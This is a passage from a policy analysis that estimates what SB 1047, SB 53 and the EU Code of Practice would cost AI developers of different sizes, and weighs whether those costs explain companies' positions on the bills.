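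That price is well above the $1 per 10^18 operations at which the two conditions coincide, so the $100 million condition would have excluded nobody when the Legislature voted. The smallest covered model would have cost about $260 million to train.

The dollar condition starts to matter as prices fall. The next table assumes that the cost of an operation falls by 28 percent a year, the depreciation rate Cottier and colleagues used for chips, and leaves out the bill's inflation adjustment.

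| Years later | Price per 10^18 operations | Cost of a 10^26 run | Smallest run the bill covers | Cost of that run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2.60 | $260 million | 10^26 | $260 million |
| 2 | $1.36 | $136 million | 10^26 | $136 million |
| 3 | $0.99 | $99 million | 1.01 × 10^26 | $100 million |
| 5 | $0.52 | $52 million | 1.9 × 10^26 | $100 million |
| 8 | $0.20 | $20 million | 5.1 × 10^26 | $100 million |

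The cost of the smallest training run SB 1047 covers falls for the first three years, then stays at $100 million while the compute used in that run grows. By the eighth year, a developer could train a model with five times the original compute threshold without any duties under the bill.

The cost of a 10^26-operation run would fall to $100 million sooner for developers who train with less precise arithmetic. Chips do about 1.5 times as many operations per second at the lower precision MiniMax used for one of its models. At that speed, the run costs about $170 million and reaches $100 million in under two years.

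But rental prices may not fall steadily. Anthropic told investors that compute under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals, Nolan reported. The Information has since reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates.

Casper and colleagues recommend that a rule apply to any developer that crosses either a cost threshold or a compute threshold, so that developers cannot escape it by keeping one figure low. The 10^26 run that costs $20 million in the eighth year would still be covered. But as compute became cheaper, the rule would also cover small companies that the $100 million condition excluded.

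### Would the bill soon have covered start-ups?

Andreessen Horowitz called it "a virtual certainty" that the thresholds would soon cover many start-ups. It cited Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years at little extra cost, and compared the thresholds to 1990s export controls on supercomputers, which would now apply to smartphones.

The smartphone comparison works for a rule with only a compute threshold. SB 1047 also had a dollar threshold, and a smartphone costs far less than the supercomputer it matches. As chips got cheaper, models would eventually have fallen outside the bill, as the table above shows. The argument was stronger for fine-tuning, which had no dollar minimum until the August amendments. Fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations would have cost about $78 million at $2.60 per 10^18 operations, and about $16 million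 five years later.

Rising budgets could still have brought start-ups under the bill. Suppose a start-up's largest run cost $10 million at cloud prices in August 2024, and that cost grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, the rate Cottier and colleagues found for frontier models at cloud prices. It would reach $100 million in early 2027, or in late 2027 if it only doubled each year. Few start-ups could raise money that fast. If a $100 million run took 22.6 percent of the research compute budget, as at MiniMax, the start-up would need about $442 million a year for research compute alone.

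The record since 2024 does not support the claim that early-stage companies routinely exceeded the threshold. The first model that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10^26 operations to train was Grok-3, released in February 2025, more than four months after the veto. Its developer, xAI, was young but had far more money than an ordinary start-up. MiniMax's final training runs for 2025 combined cost about a third of the minimum the bill set for covering a single model.

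Andreessen Horowitz may have meant something broader by "training costs". MiniMax and Z.ai each spent more than $100 million a year on research compute, so the firm's claim holds for well-funded companies if training costs include all their experiments, but the bill did not count them that way.

The firm was right that the number of covered models would grow. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If each developer had four of them, the 30 models would come from seven or eight developers. Some of the 200 would also cost less than $100 million, since at the prices assumed above a run would need about 1.6 × 10^26 operations to reach that cost by 2030.

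### Compliance as a share of each budget

The shares below are for three developers, each training one model a year.

The first is a start-up just above SB 1047's threshold, with a $100 million run and no safety framework. This is the least favourable case because the smallest covered run would have cost about $260 million at 2024 and 2025 prices. Its amortised cost is half the cloud price, and its hardware costs 20 times the amortised cost, as with GPT-4. Its research compute is estimated from MiniMax's ratio and makes up 42 percent of company spending, as at Anthropic in 2025.

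The second is a leading laboratory in 2026, based on Anthropic, with a mature framework. Its final training run costs $400 million amortised, or $800 million at cloud prices. Doubling the minimum for the first half of the year gives annual research compute of $8.9 billion, a cautious figure because spending has risen since. Operating expenses for the year are $52 billion if the fourth quarter matches the third.

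The third is a low-cost open-weight developer with the same research compute as MiniMax and a training run of 10^25 operations, exactly at the EU threshold. At $2.60 per 10^18 operations, that run costs $26 million.

| Yearly budget | Start-up just above the threshold | Leading laboratory, 2026 | Low-cost open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run, cloud price | $100 million | $800 million | $26 million |
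| Final run, amortised | $50 million | $400 million | $13 million |
| Hardware purchase | $1 billion | $8 billion | $260 million |
| Research compute | $442 million | $8.9 billion | $141 million |
| Company spending | $1.05 billion | $52 billion | $333 million |

The Future Society's published estimate of the EU cost at 10^26 FLOP is €1.41 million ($1.5 million). Setting every input to its pessimistic value raises it to €10.6 million ($11.5 million). The same pessimistic inputs give €5.0 million ($5.4 million) at 10^25 FLOP, including two outside evaluations because the study assumed a 50 percent chance of failing an evaluation. The SB 1047 figures are first-year totals for each kind of developer. The low totals exclude extra security and safeguards, and the high totals include them.

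| Developer and rule | Cost ($ million) | Final run, cloud price | Final run, amortised | Hardware purchase | Research compute | Company spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up: EU, published | 1.5 | 1.5% | 3.1% | 0.15% | 0.35% | 0.15% |
| Start-up: EU, pessimistic | 11.5 | 11.5% | 23% | 1.2% | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| Start-up: SB 1047 | 2.3–26.8 | 2.3–27% | 4.6–54% | 0.2–2.7% | 0.5–6.1% | 0.2–2.6% |
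| Start-up: SB 1047 with security and safeguards | 6.9–53.9 | 6.9–54% | 14–108% | 0.7–5.4% | 1.6–12% | 0.7–5.2% |
| Laboratory: EU, published | 1.5 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.003% |
| Laboratory: EU, pessimistic | 11.5 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.14% | 0.13% | 0.02% |
| Laboratory: SB 1047 | 0.9–13.0 | 0.1–1.6% | 0.2–3.3% | 0.01–0.16% | 0.01–0.15% | 0.002–0.03% |
| Laboratory: SB 1047 with security and safeguards | 1.9–59.0 | 0.2–7.4% | 0.5–15% | 0.02–0.7% | 0.02–0.7% | 0.004–0.1% |
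| Open-weight: EU, published | 1.1 | 4.1% | 8.2% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Open-weight: EU, pessimistic | 5.4 | 21% | 42% | 2.1% | 3.8% | 1.6% |

The Future Society's 0.07 percent becomes 1.5 percent when the budget is a $100 million run instead of an investment of nearly €2 billion.

For the leading laboratory, compliance would cost less than 1 percent of both research compute and company spending under every estimate. The highest share of research compute, 0.7 percent, includes $46 million for 50 extra security staff. Compliance costs exceed 5 percent only when they are compared with a single final training run and include those staff.

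The start-up's shares are larger and much less certain. Its SB 1047 duties cost 2 to 27 percent of the run's cloud price, depending mostly on how many people test the model. At the more realistic price of $260 million for a run of 10^26 operations, the range falls to 0.9 to 10 percent. With Cottier and colleagues' lowest multiple, 1.2, the start-up's research compute would be $120 million instead of $442 million, and the duties would take 1.9 to 22 percent of that amount.

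SB 1047 would not have covered the open-weight developer, whose run is a tenth of the required size. If it had, compliance would have cost a company starting from nothing between 9 and 103 percent of the cost of the run, so the thresholds exempted small developers, whose burden would have been heaviest relative to their budgets. DeepSeek-V3 would probably fall outside the EU presumption too. Even at the lowest price in Denain and Wu's range, $1.20 per 10^18 operations, $6 million buys only 5 × 10^24 operations.

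Companies took their positions on SB 1047 in 2024, when budgets were smaller. The mature developer's compliance cost of $1.9 million to $59.0 million would have been 0.4 to 12 percent of what OpenAI spent on final training runs that year, and 0.04 to 1.2 percent of what it spent on research compute. The timing matters even more for Anthropic, which was growing from a smaller base. A cost of $59 million was 14 percent of its total compute spending in 2023 and is 0.15 percent at its late-2026 rate.

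The cost of filters does not shrink in this way, because it grows with use. Downing's figures do reduce the earlier estimate, which assumed that Anthropic spent 40 percent of its revenue on running models. If less than a third of its compute bill went to serving customers in the first half of 2026, it spent at most 18 percent. Filters that take 5 percent of the cost of running a model would cost Anthropic about $0.6 billion a year instead of $1.3 billion. That is still about 0.9 percent of its operating expenses at the third quarter's rate, more than all the other items together, but Anthropic was already paying it without SB 1047.

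### How large the cost would have to be

The table shows, in millions of dollars, the compliance costs that would equal 5 percent and 10 percent of each training budget.

| Budget | Start-up just above the threshold | Leading laboratory, 2026 | Low-cost open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run, cloud price | 5 / 10 | 40 / 80 | 1.3 / 2.6 |
| Final run, amortised | 2.5 / 5 | 20 / 40 | 0.7 / 1.3 |
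| Hardware purchase | 50 / 100 | 400 / 800 | 13 / 26 |
| Research compute | 22 / 44 | 445 / 890 | 7 / 14 |
| Company spending | 52 / 105 | 2,600 / 5,200 | 17 / 33 |

For the start-up, 5 percent of the training run's cost is about $5 million, enough to pay five or six technical employees at the high staff rate of $920,000 a year. The middle estimate of compliance costs, $7.8 million, is between 5 and 10 percent of the run's cost. For the leading laboratory, 5 percent of research compute spending is $445 million, which would pay about 480 technical staff at the same rate and is far more than either set of rules would require it to spend.

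The calculation also works in reverse. A cost C is below 5 percent of any training run that costs more than C ÷ 0.05:

- The published EU cost of $1.5 million is below 5 percent for runs above about $31 million.
- The middle SB 1047 estimate for a mature developer, $3.5 million, is below 5 percent for runs above $70 million, so it would have been below 5 percent for every covered model.
- The middle estimate for a developer starting from nothing, $7.8 million, needs a run of at least $156 million. With security and safeguards the middle value rises to about $19 million, and the run has to cost at least $386 million.

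SB 1047's $100 million threshold was therefore high enough to keep compliance costs small for prepared developers, but not for unprepared ones whose only model cost just over $100 million to train. Few such models could have existed while compute cost $2.60 per 10^18 operations, because the bill's compute condition excluded training runs below about $260 million. Such models would have become possible as the price fell towards $1.

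### Several models and several laws

Some compliance work is the same however many models a company trains, so the average cost per model falls with each one. For the developer starting from nothing, the first covered model costs $2.3 million to $26.8 million and each further model in the same year costs $1.3 million to $12.3 million. The average per model is

(A + (n − 1) × B) ÷ n,

where A is the cost of the first model, B the cost of each further one and n the number of models. Three models cost an average of $1.6 million to $17.1 million each, and five cost $1.5 million to $15.2 million. However many models the company trains, the average cannot fall below B, because the company has to test every model. With runs of $100 million each, the share falls from 2.3–27 percent for one model to 1.5–15 percent for five.

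The saving is smaller under the EU estimate. Compliance costs about $1.3 million per model for a developer with three models at 10^26 FLOP, if it pays for its quality management system once, compared with $1.5 million for a single model.

That comparison assumes that the training budget grows with the number of models. If a start-up instead divides the same $100 million equally between three runs, it spends $33 million on each. None of the models is covered by SB 1047, so its cost under that bill falls to zero. At $2.60 per 10^18 operations, $33 million buys about 1.3 × 10^25, which puts all three models above the EU threshold. Using the published estimate of $1.1 million for a model of about that size, the start-up's EU compliance cost rises to $3.2 million, from $1.5 million for the single large run.

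The cost would also rise if the start-up had to comply with more than one law. Paying separately for SB 1047 and the EU rules would bring the total to between $3.8 million and $38.3 million, or 4 to 38 percent of a $100 million run. If one set of tests satisfied both, the start-up would save the smaller of its two testing bills, which is $1.1 million in the low case and $10.7 million in the high case. The total would then be $2.7 million to $27.6 million, 3 to 17 percent more than for SB 1047 alone. The actual total would fall between the separate and shared testing cases, since the two sets of tests overlap only in part.

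Paperwork overlaps less because each authority sets its own forms and deadlines. Rinehart's estimates of first-year costs under New York's RAISE Act range from about $0.16 million to $1.1 million. If ten states each passed a law with that much paperwork and none accepted another's documents, the start-up would pay $1.6 million to $11 million. The upper figure is 11 percent of the cost of its training run and more than the middle estimate for all of SB 1047. The leading laboratory would pay the same amount, at most 0.02 percent of its yearly spending.

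## Whether direct cost could have decided company positions

Besides the direct cost of staff time and audit fees, a developer under SB 1047 could have faced fines, damages, delayed releases and a court order to stop a model. These other consequences affect the value a developer puts on the rest of the rule. Direct cost decides a developer's position only if that value is positive but smaller than the direct cost.

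The calculations below use two developers from the cost comparison. One is a leading laboratory with a mature framework and an $800 million training run at cloud prices. The other is a start-up with no framework and a $100 million run. The middle estimate of first-year direct cost, excluding the cost of extra security and safeguards, is $3.5 million for the laboratory and $7.8 million for the start-up.

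### Penalties and damages

Under the final text of SB 1047, the Attorney General could seek a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of a model's training compute for a first violation and up to 30 percent for a later one. The maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million for the start-up, and $80 million and $240 million for the laboratory.

The penalties would have applied only to violations on or after 1 January 2026 that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent risk to public safety. Property damage of any size could count, so the bar was lower than the one in Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, which says a company could be fined only if its violation caused or materially enabled a critical harm. But a late report or a thin protocol that endangered nobody would not have brought these penalties.

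A 1 percent yearly chance of a first penalty has an expected cost of $0.8 million a year for the laboratory and $0.1 million for the start-up. For that expected cost to equal the middle direct cost, the yearly chance would have to be 4.4 percent for the laboratory and 78 percent for the start-up.

The Attorney General could also recover monetary and punitive damages, which could be much larger, and the bill voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability to its customers. Apart from mass casualties, a critical harm generally meant at least $500 million in losses. If a developer had a 0.1 percent chance each year of having to pay that sum in full, its expected cost would be $0.5 million a year. The expected cost would be $5 million at 1 percent and $25 million at 5 percent.

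Those figures overstate what the bill would have added, because victims could already sue for negligence. Suppose a $500 million harm has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, and the bill raises the chance that a court holds the developer responsible from 20 to 50 percent. The added expected cost is $1.5 million a year (0.01 × 0.3 × $500 million). For a $10 billion catastrophe, it is $30 million. A start-up worth $300 million could lose at most $300 million, so its owners would count only that much of a larger harm.

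Nobody has good estimates of these chances. Two careful lawyers' estimates could differ by a factor of ten, enough to move expected liability from well below the direct cost to well above it.

### A later release

SB 1047 set no waiting period. It would have delayed a model only if the required tests took longer than the ones the developer already ran, or if they turned up a risk that the developer had to fix first.

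Delay is expensive for a company with large sales. Anthropic took in $16.95 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), or about $1.29 billion a week. At that rate, it takes in $3.5 million, the middle figure for the laboratory's direct cost, in about 27 minutes. Older models keep selling during a delay, so the company loses only the extra revenue the new model would have brought. If a new model adds 10 percent to revenue, a week's delay costs $129 million and six weeks cost $774 million, though the company may earn some of that later.

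The gap was smaller when companies took their positions. Revenue in that quarter was up 1,127 percent from a year earlier, so revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was about $1.38 billion, or $105 million a week. On the same assumption, a week's delay then cost $10.5 million. If revenue had also grown tenfold in the year before that, a week's delay in the summer of 2024 would have cost about $1 million, less than the cost of a year's compliance. However, companies were planning for growth, and the bill's audits and penalties would not have started until 2026.

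According to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic has since chosen to delay the first stage of training its next models by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. It wanted time to better protect the models' weights and improve their alignment, meaning how reliably they act as intended. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, which delayed some launches. More than 100 staff are moving from capability work to safety and security, on top of dozens who moved earlier. At the salaries used for the SB 1047 estimate, 100 technical staff cost $46 million to $92 million a year. The highest estimate for the laboratory, including 50 extra security staff, was $59.0 million.

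*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks is almost half the lead.

Both large laboratories had also paused some training in the summer after safety incidents, Anthropic for several weeks and OpenAI for two weeks, as Nolan (2026) reported in September. These pauses show that a developer will sometimes accept costs far above SB 1047's direct cost for the sake of safety, but a company can end its own pause whenever it likes, so it might not accept the same delay from a regulator. However, each company would lose less of its lead if the delay applied to all of them, and Amodei has asked Congress to slow the whole industry.

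Government access before release could also postpone sales. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). If a developer waited the full 30 days, the cost would be about $553 million under the 10 percent assumption. If the government tested the model while the developer was still running its own tests, the cost could be close to zero.

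### An order to stop a model

The Attorney General could seek penalties only after harm or when risk was imminent, but could ask a court for an injunction, an order to do or stop something, over any violation. Anthropic still called this power "a vector for overreach" in August 2024. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, was less worried. He wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that Californian courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

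The federal government stopped two models in June 2026 without going to court. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, the Commerce Department cited undefined national security concerns and ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. Anthropic shut the models down. The administration blamed a "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards. According to the newsletter issue *AI #173*, the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to fix some code, and older models easily found the same weaknesses.

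Lawfare dates the order to 12 June and the models' return to 1 July, 19 days later. Anthropic's total revenue over 19 days was about $1.7 billion at its average rate for the first half of 2026, or $3.5 billion at the third-quarter rate. If the two models brought in 30 percent of revenue and half of that moved to older models, the order cost $260 million to $525 million, between 70 and 150 times the laboratory's middle direct cost. The case shows how much a stop can cost, but it is weak evidence of how often California would have sought one, because SB 1047 would have required the state to persuade a judge and an export-control order does not.

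The next table shows the annual probability at which each loss's expected cost would equal the middle direct cost. The start-up's figures are based on revenue of $100 million a year, all from the one model. The laboratory's are based on the same assumptions as above, with a 30-day stop at the third-quarter rate.

| Loss | Laboratory: size | Laboratory: chance that equals $3.5 million | Start-up: size | Start-up: chance that equals $7.8 million |
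|---|---|---|---|---|
| First penalty | $80 million | 4.4% | $10 million | 78% |
| Later penalty | $240 million | 1.5% | $30 million | 26% |
| $500 million harm, paid in full | $500 million | 0.7% | $500 million | 1.6% |
| Six weeks' delay | $774 million | 0.5% | $11.5 million | 68% |
| Model stopped for 30 days | $829 million | 0.4% | $8.2 million | 95% |

For the laboratory, the expected cost of liability, delay or a stop exceeds the direct cost even when the chance of it happening is below 1 percent. At the highest direct cost, $59.0 million, that chance would have to be 12 percent for the $500 million harm and about 8 percent for the delay. For the start-up, only a large damages claim has an expected cost that matches the direct cost at a low probability. Direct cost is therefore a more plausible motive for small developers than for large ones.

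### Anthropic's change of position

Anthropic is the only large developer known to have changed its view of SB 1047 while legislators were rewriting it. On 23 July 2024, Anthropic wrote that it "does not support SB 1047 in its current form". It promised to support the bill if legislators made all its proposed changes, but made no commitment if they made only some. On 21 August, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this. It judged the new text to be about halfway between the original and its own proposal.

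V − C went from below zero to probably above it in four weeks. A fall in direct cost or a rise in V could have caused the change. The table sorts the changes Calvin lists, together with the earlier start of the audits.

| Change in August 2024 | Direct work | Exposure to enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties only after harm or imminent risk | same | lower |
| No penalty of perjury | same | lower |
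| Injunctions on ordinary legal terms, with no mention of shutdown or deletion | same | lower |
| "Reasonable care" in place of "reasonable assurance" | slightly lower | lower |
| Responsibility only for harm the developer caused or materially enabled | same | lower |
| No Frontier Model Division | lower (no fees) | lower |
| $10 million minimum for fine-tuning | lower for those below it | lower for those below it |
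| Specific tests recorded before release instead of before training | lower | same |
| Contractors may use the developer's whistleblower channel | lower | same |
| No uniform price schedule | lower | slightly lower |
| Redacted protocol and audit report made public | higher | higher |
| Yearly audits from 2026 instead of 2028 | higher | higher |
| Binding state rules for auditors | uncertain | uncertain |

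Five of the thirteen changes reduced developers' exposure to enforcement but barely changed their compliance work. Three mainly reduced the work, two reduced both, and two added work.

The August changes cut each developer's direct cost only slightly, by perhaps $2.5 million a year. Dropping the Division's fees while starting audits earlier would have saved each developer at most $1.5 million a year at first, according to the earlier calculation. The old contractor rule would have cost another $0.65 million if 100,000 contract workers each spent 15 minutes on a notice at $26 an hour. The total is rounded up to allow for test records.

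Under the middle estimate for the new text, that saving alone could have changed Anthropic's position only if V had been between $3.5 million and $6 million, a narrow range for a company deciding how it wants the state to regulate its main product.

Anthropic also changed its position although legislators had rejected several of its requests to reduce compliance work. In August, it listed the customer checks for cloud providers, the short deadline for incident reports and the breadth of the whistleblower rules as unresolved. Legislators had mostly accepted its requests about enforcement. Anthropic suggested the amendment that ended lawsuits over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe, according to Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions*. The state could still seek an injunction, or a penalty for imminent risk.

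Fear of liability does not fully explain the change either, because in July Anthropic had proposed making a developer partly liable for a catastrophe if flaws in its safety plan materially contributed, even if someone else set it off. It objected to having officials who had never built a frontier model decide in advance what a good plan contained, before the field had settled practices. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an earlier version of the bill, the Division would have advised the Attorney General on potential violations, so its opinion of a plan could have led to a lawsuit.

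Anthropic's objection was partly about direct cost. The company feared that agencies would be wrong about what worked and impose burdensome requirements. If the Division had required tests costing $30 million a year, for example, developers would have had to pay for the staff time and compute. An estimate based on the bill's text leaves out requirements that a regulator might have added later. The August amendments reduced that risk, and the letters don't contain enough information to estimate its size.

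The episode is therefore good evidence that ordinary compliance costs did not decide Anthropic's position. It is weaker evidence about which amendment did, because the amendments came as a package. Other developers may have weighed them differently.

### Opponents with nothing to pay

When the Assembly voted, no existing model had reached the $100 million threshold, according to ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*. Nobody yet faced any direct cost, and only a few companies could expect to soon. Universities, trade associations, investors and most start-ups had no plans to train a covered model, so their direct cost was zero and they would have taken the same position if compliance had been free.

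Some companies worried about derivative models. SB 1047 counted unmodified copies, lightly fine-tuned copies and copies combined with other software as derivatives of the covered model, and left the duties for them with the original developer. A small company that adapted a model in these ways had no duties itself, but the original developer had a reason to restrict what the small company could do with the model.

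Open weights raised a related problem. The bill required developers to take reasonable care that a model and its derivatives did not cause critical harm, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it, but anyone can remove the safeguards once the weights are public. Kevin McKinley, a Meta policy manager, told the Los Angeles Times editorial board that Meta shared the bill's goals but worried about its effect on open-source innovation, and called it "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix" (*This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears*, Los Angeles Times, 2024).

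Meta was likely to train covered models, so it would have faced some direct cost. But its objection was about whether it could keep releasing its Llama models openly. Developers had downloaded Llama 3 about 20 million times since April. If the bill had threatened open release, reimbursing all of Meta's compliance costs would not have removed the threat.

Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, still opposed SB 1047 after the amendments, although Stanford would not have paid for any audits under the bill. The Los Angeles Times quoted him as calling the amendments "more about optics than substance" because they did little for academic institutions and open-source communities.

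The concern about future thresholds involved direct cost. Andreessen Horowitz expected the bill to reach many start-ups in time, and the state could have changed the compute threshold from 2027. If five of the firm's nearly 100 AI companies eventually trained covered models, their first-year costs would total $39 million, at $7.8 million each. If the firm owned a fifth of each company, its share would be $7.8 million, about 0.02 percent of its $35 billion in committed capital. The cost would matter to each start-up, but it seems unlikely to have decided the position of an investor of that size.

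Companies that feared losing access to open models had more at stake. In a hypothetical case, if 1,000 small companies each paid an extra $200,000 a year for commercial models because a developer had stopped releasing weights, they would together lose $200 million a year. Companies with no duties under the bill could therefore reasonably care more about its effects than the companies it covered. These losses would occur only if developers stopped releasing weights, and nobody could test in 2024 whether they would.

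### Reactions to SB 53

SB 53 allows a rough comparison because it kept the written safety plan and dropped much of the rest. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, by September 2025 legislators had removed the outside audits planned for 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and taken contractors out of the whistleblower rules.

The duty-by-duty table suggests that a mature developer not required to do the audit, shutdown capability and attribution work would pay roughly $0.4 million to $5.8 million in the first year. The middle value is about $1.6 million, compared with $3.5 million under SB 1047.

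Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, the first large AI company to do so, according to the public broadcaster KQED. In its endorsement, Anthropic (2025) approved of disclosure in place of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047, and noted that many developers already did what SB 53 required. It also argued that without the bill, competition might push developers to cut back their safety programmes. As with the misuse filters, this makes V positive for a company that already spends heavily on safety.

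In the same announcement, Anthropic wanted developers to disclose more detail about their tests than the bill required. Its 2026 *Policy on the AI Exponential* went further, proposing that the government be able to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe and that developers protect their whole development environment against state attackers. Either requirement could cost more than anything in SB 1047. A company trying mainly to limit its compliance costs would be unlikely to ask for this, though by then Anthropic was much richer and already did much of the work.

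The trade groups reacted differently. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet, which had asked for a veto of SB 1047, opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it further. They acknowledged the improvements. Their remaining complaints, as the California State Assembly quotes them, were mostly about:

- a test based on the developer's size instead of the model's risk
- unclear responsibility when another company modifies a model
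- the safety of trade secrets and security information held by the state
- a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error, with no 60-day period to correct it

They also thought quarterly reports on internal use were unnecessary, a minor complaint about the work involved. Cutting the direct cost by more than half had softened their opposition but not ended it.

SB 53 also cut the penalties and removed the duty of reasonable care, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of direct cost. It does show that a much lower cost was not enough to win these groups over. Others received the bill more warmly, and KQED's headline, *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, described the result well.

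### Reactions to the EU Code

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Code of Practice after objecting to SB 1047 in letters to Californian lawmakers. The Code requires more testing than SB 1047 would have, at up to $11.5 million per model on the pessimistic estimate. The maximum EU fine, 3% of turnover, would be about $2 billion at Anthropic's late-2026 rate, which is 25 times SB 1047's maximum penalty for a first violation on an $800 million training run.

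Refusing to sign the Code saves little, as in Meta's case, so signing shows that these companies preferred the Code to proving compliance another way. It does not show that they do not mind such costs or that they would have voted for the Act. Still, a direct cost of this size was not enough to make them leave the European market.

In August 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it had signed the Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency, objecting to duplicate and inconsistent requirements (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). By the earlier estimate, sharing one set of tests between two laws would save at most $10.7 million, about 0.03 percent of what OpenAI spent in 2025. It seems unlikely that this saving was OpenAI's main reason for wanting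 recognition, which would also have spared the company a second regulator with its own view of what counts as safe.

Lehane did mention compliance costs, but those of small developers rather than his own company's. He asked California to exempt small developers from requirements that "larger companies are in a better position to bear", and warned that a liability regime could drive them out of the state. This fits the estimates of compliance cost as a share of each developer's budget.

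### The veto message

Newsom (2024) did not mention developers' compliance costs in his veto message. His main objection was that the bill covered models based on the cost and size of their training, which could give the public "a false sense of security". He said smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards even to basic functions of a large system.

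Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he accepted that the state might have to act without Congress. He wanted any such law to rest on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

Newsom came closest to discussing cost when he warned about curtailing innovation and noted that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. His main objection was that the bill left out smaller models, but covering them would have made more companies pay, including those with the smallest budgets. If compliance costs had been his main concern, he would have had reason to like the $100 million threshold.

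The message is evidence only of Newsom's public reasons. He had received letters from companies, trade groups and members of Congress, and may have given weight to arguments he left out. It also doesn't show why the companies opposed the bill, although their arguments about thresholds and innovation resemble his.

### Where direct cost could still have mattered

Most of this evidence consists of public statements, which companies write to persuade. A developer worth billions would look petty if it complained about a $3 million cost, so it might talk about innovation instead. The trade groups' letter on SB 53 gives some reason for suspicion. After warning for a year about burdens on small companies, the groups objected that the law was too lenient on small developers with powerful models. Both positions fit the principle that rules should follow risk, but the groups' large members would also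 gain if the rules bound their smaller rivals.

The size of the cost is a check that does not depend on what anyone wrote. Suppose an outsider knows only that V is somewhere between −W and +W, with every value equally likely. The chance that V falls between zero and C is then

C ÷ 2W,

as long as C is smaller than W. If C is larger, the chance is one half, because direct cost then outweighs every positive value of V.

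| Developer | Range assumed for V | Chance at middle direct cost | Chance at highest direct cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | ±$500 million | 0.4% | 5.9% |
| Laboratory | ±$100 million | 1.8% | 30% |
| Start-up | ±$100 million | 3.9% | 27% |
| Start-up | ±$50 million | 7.8% | 50% |

The highest costs, including security and safeguards, are $59.0 million for the laboratory and $53.9 million for the start-up. The ranges for V are invented. The wider one suits a laboratory in 2026, given the losses from delay and stoppages above, and the narrower one may be closer to 2024. Direct cost is unlikely to have decided a large developer's position unless the bill would have forced it to hire dozens of security staff. It could well have decided the position of a start-up that trained a covered model.

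A company may also have counted the cost of later laws in other states, if it expected California's to set a pattern. In an extreme case, all 50 states would require separate paperwork at $1.1 million, the top of Rinehart's first-year range for New York's RAISE Act, and a separate audit at $3 million, for a total of $205 million a year. That is only 0.4 percent of the laboratory's yearly spending, but it raises the chance that cost was decisive from 0.4 to about 20 percent in the table's first row. It is also twice the cost of the start-up's training run.

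If direct cost influenced the largest companies, it therefore most plausibly did so through fear of precedent, and OpenAI's repeated preference for federal rules is consistent with this. Lawmakers have so far avoided the extreme case. New York amended its law to resemble SB 53, and SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services recognise equivalent federal rules. Companies could not have counted on either in 2024.

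Fixed costs also give large companies a possible reason to support a bill. If complying with SB 1047 would have cost a newcomer 2 to 27 percent of the price of its training run and an established laboratory less than 2 percent, the bill would have protected the laboratory from competition. A laboratory that cared mostly about compliance costs and market share should have welcomed it. OpenAI, Google and Meta did not, which suggests that they saw a substantial disadvantage in some other part of the bill. It is unclear from their letters whether that was liability, the rules for open weights or the prospect of regulation by 50 states.
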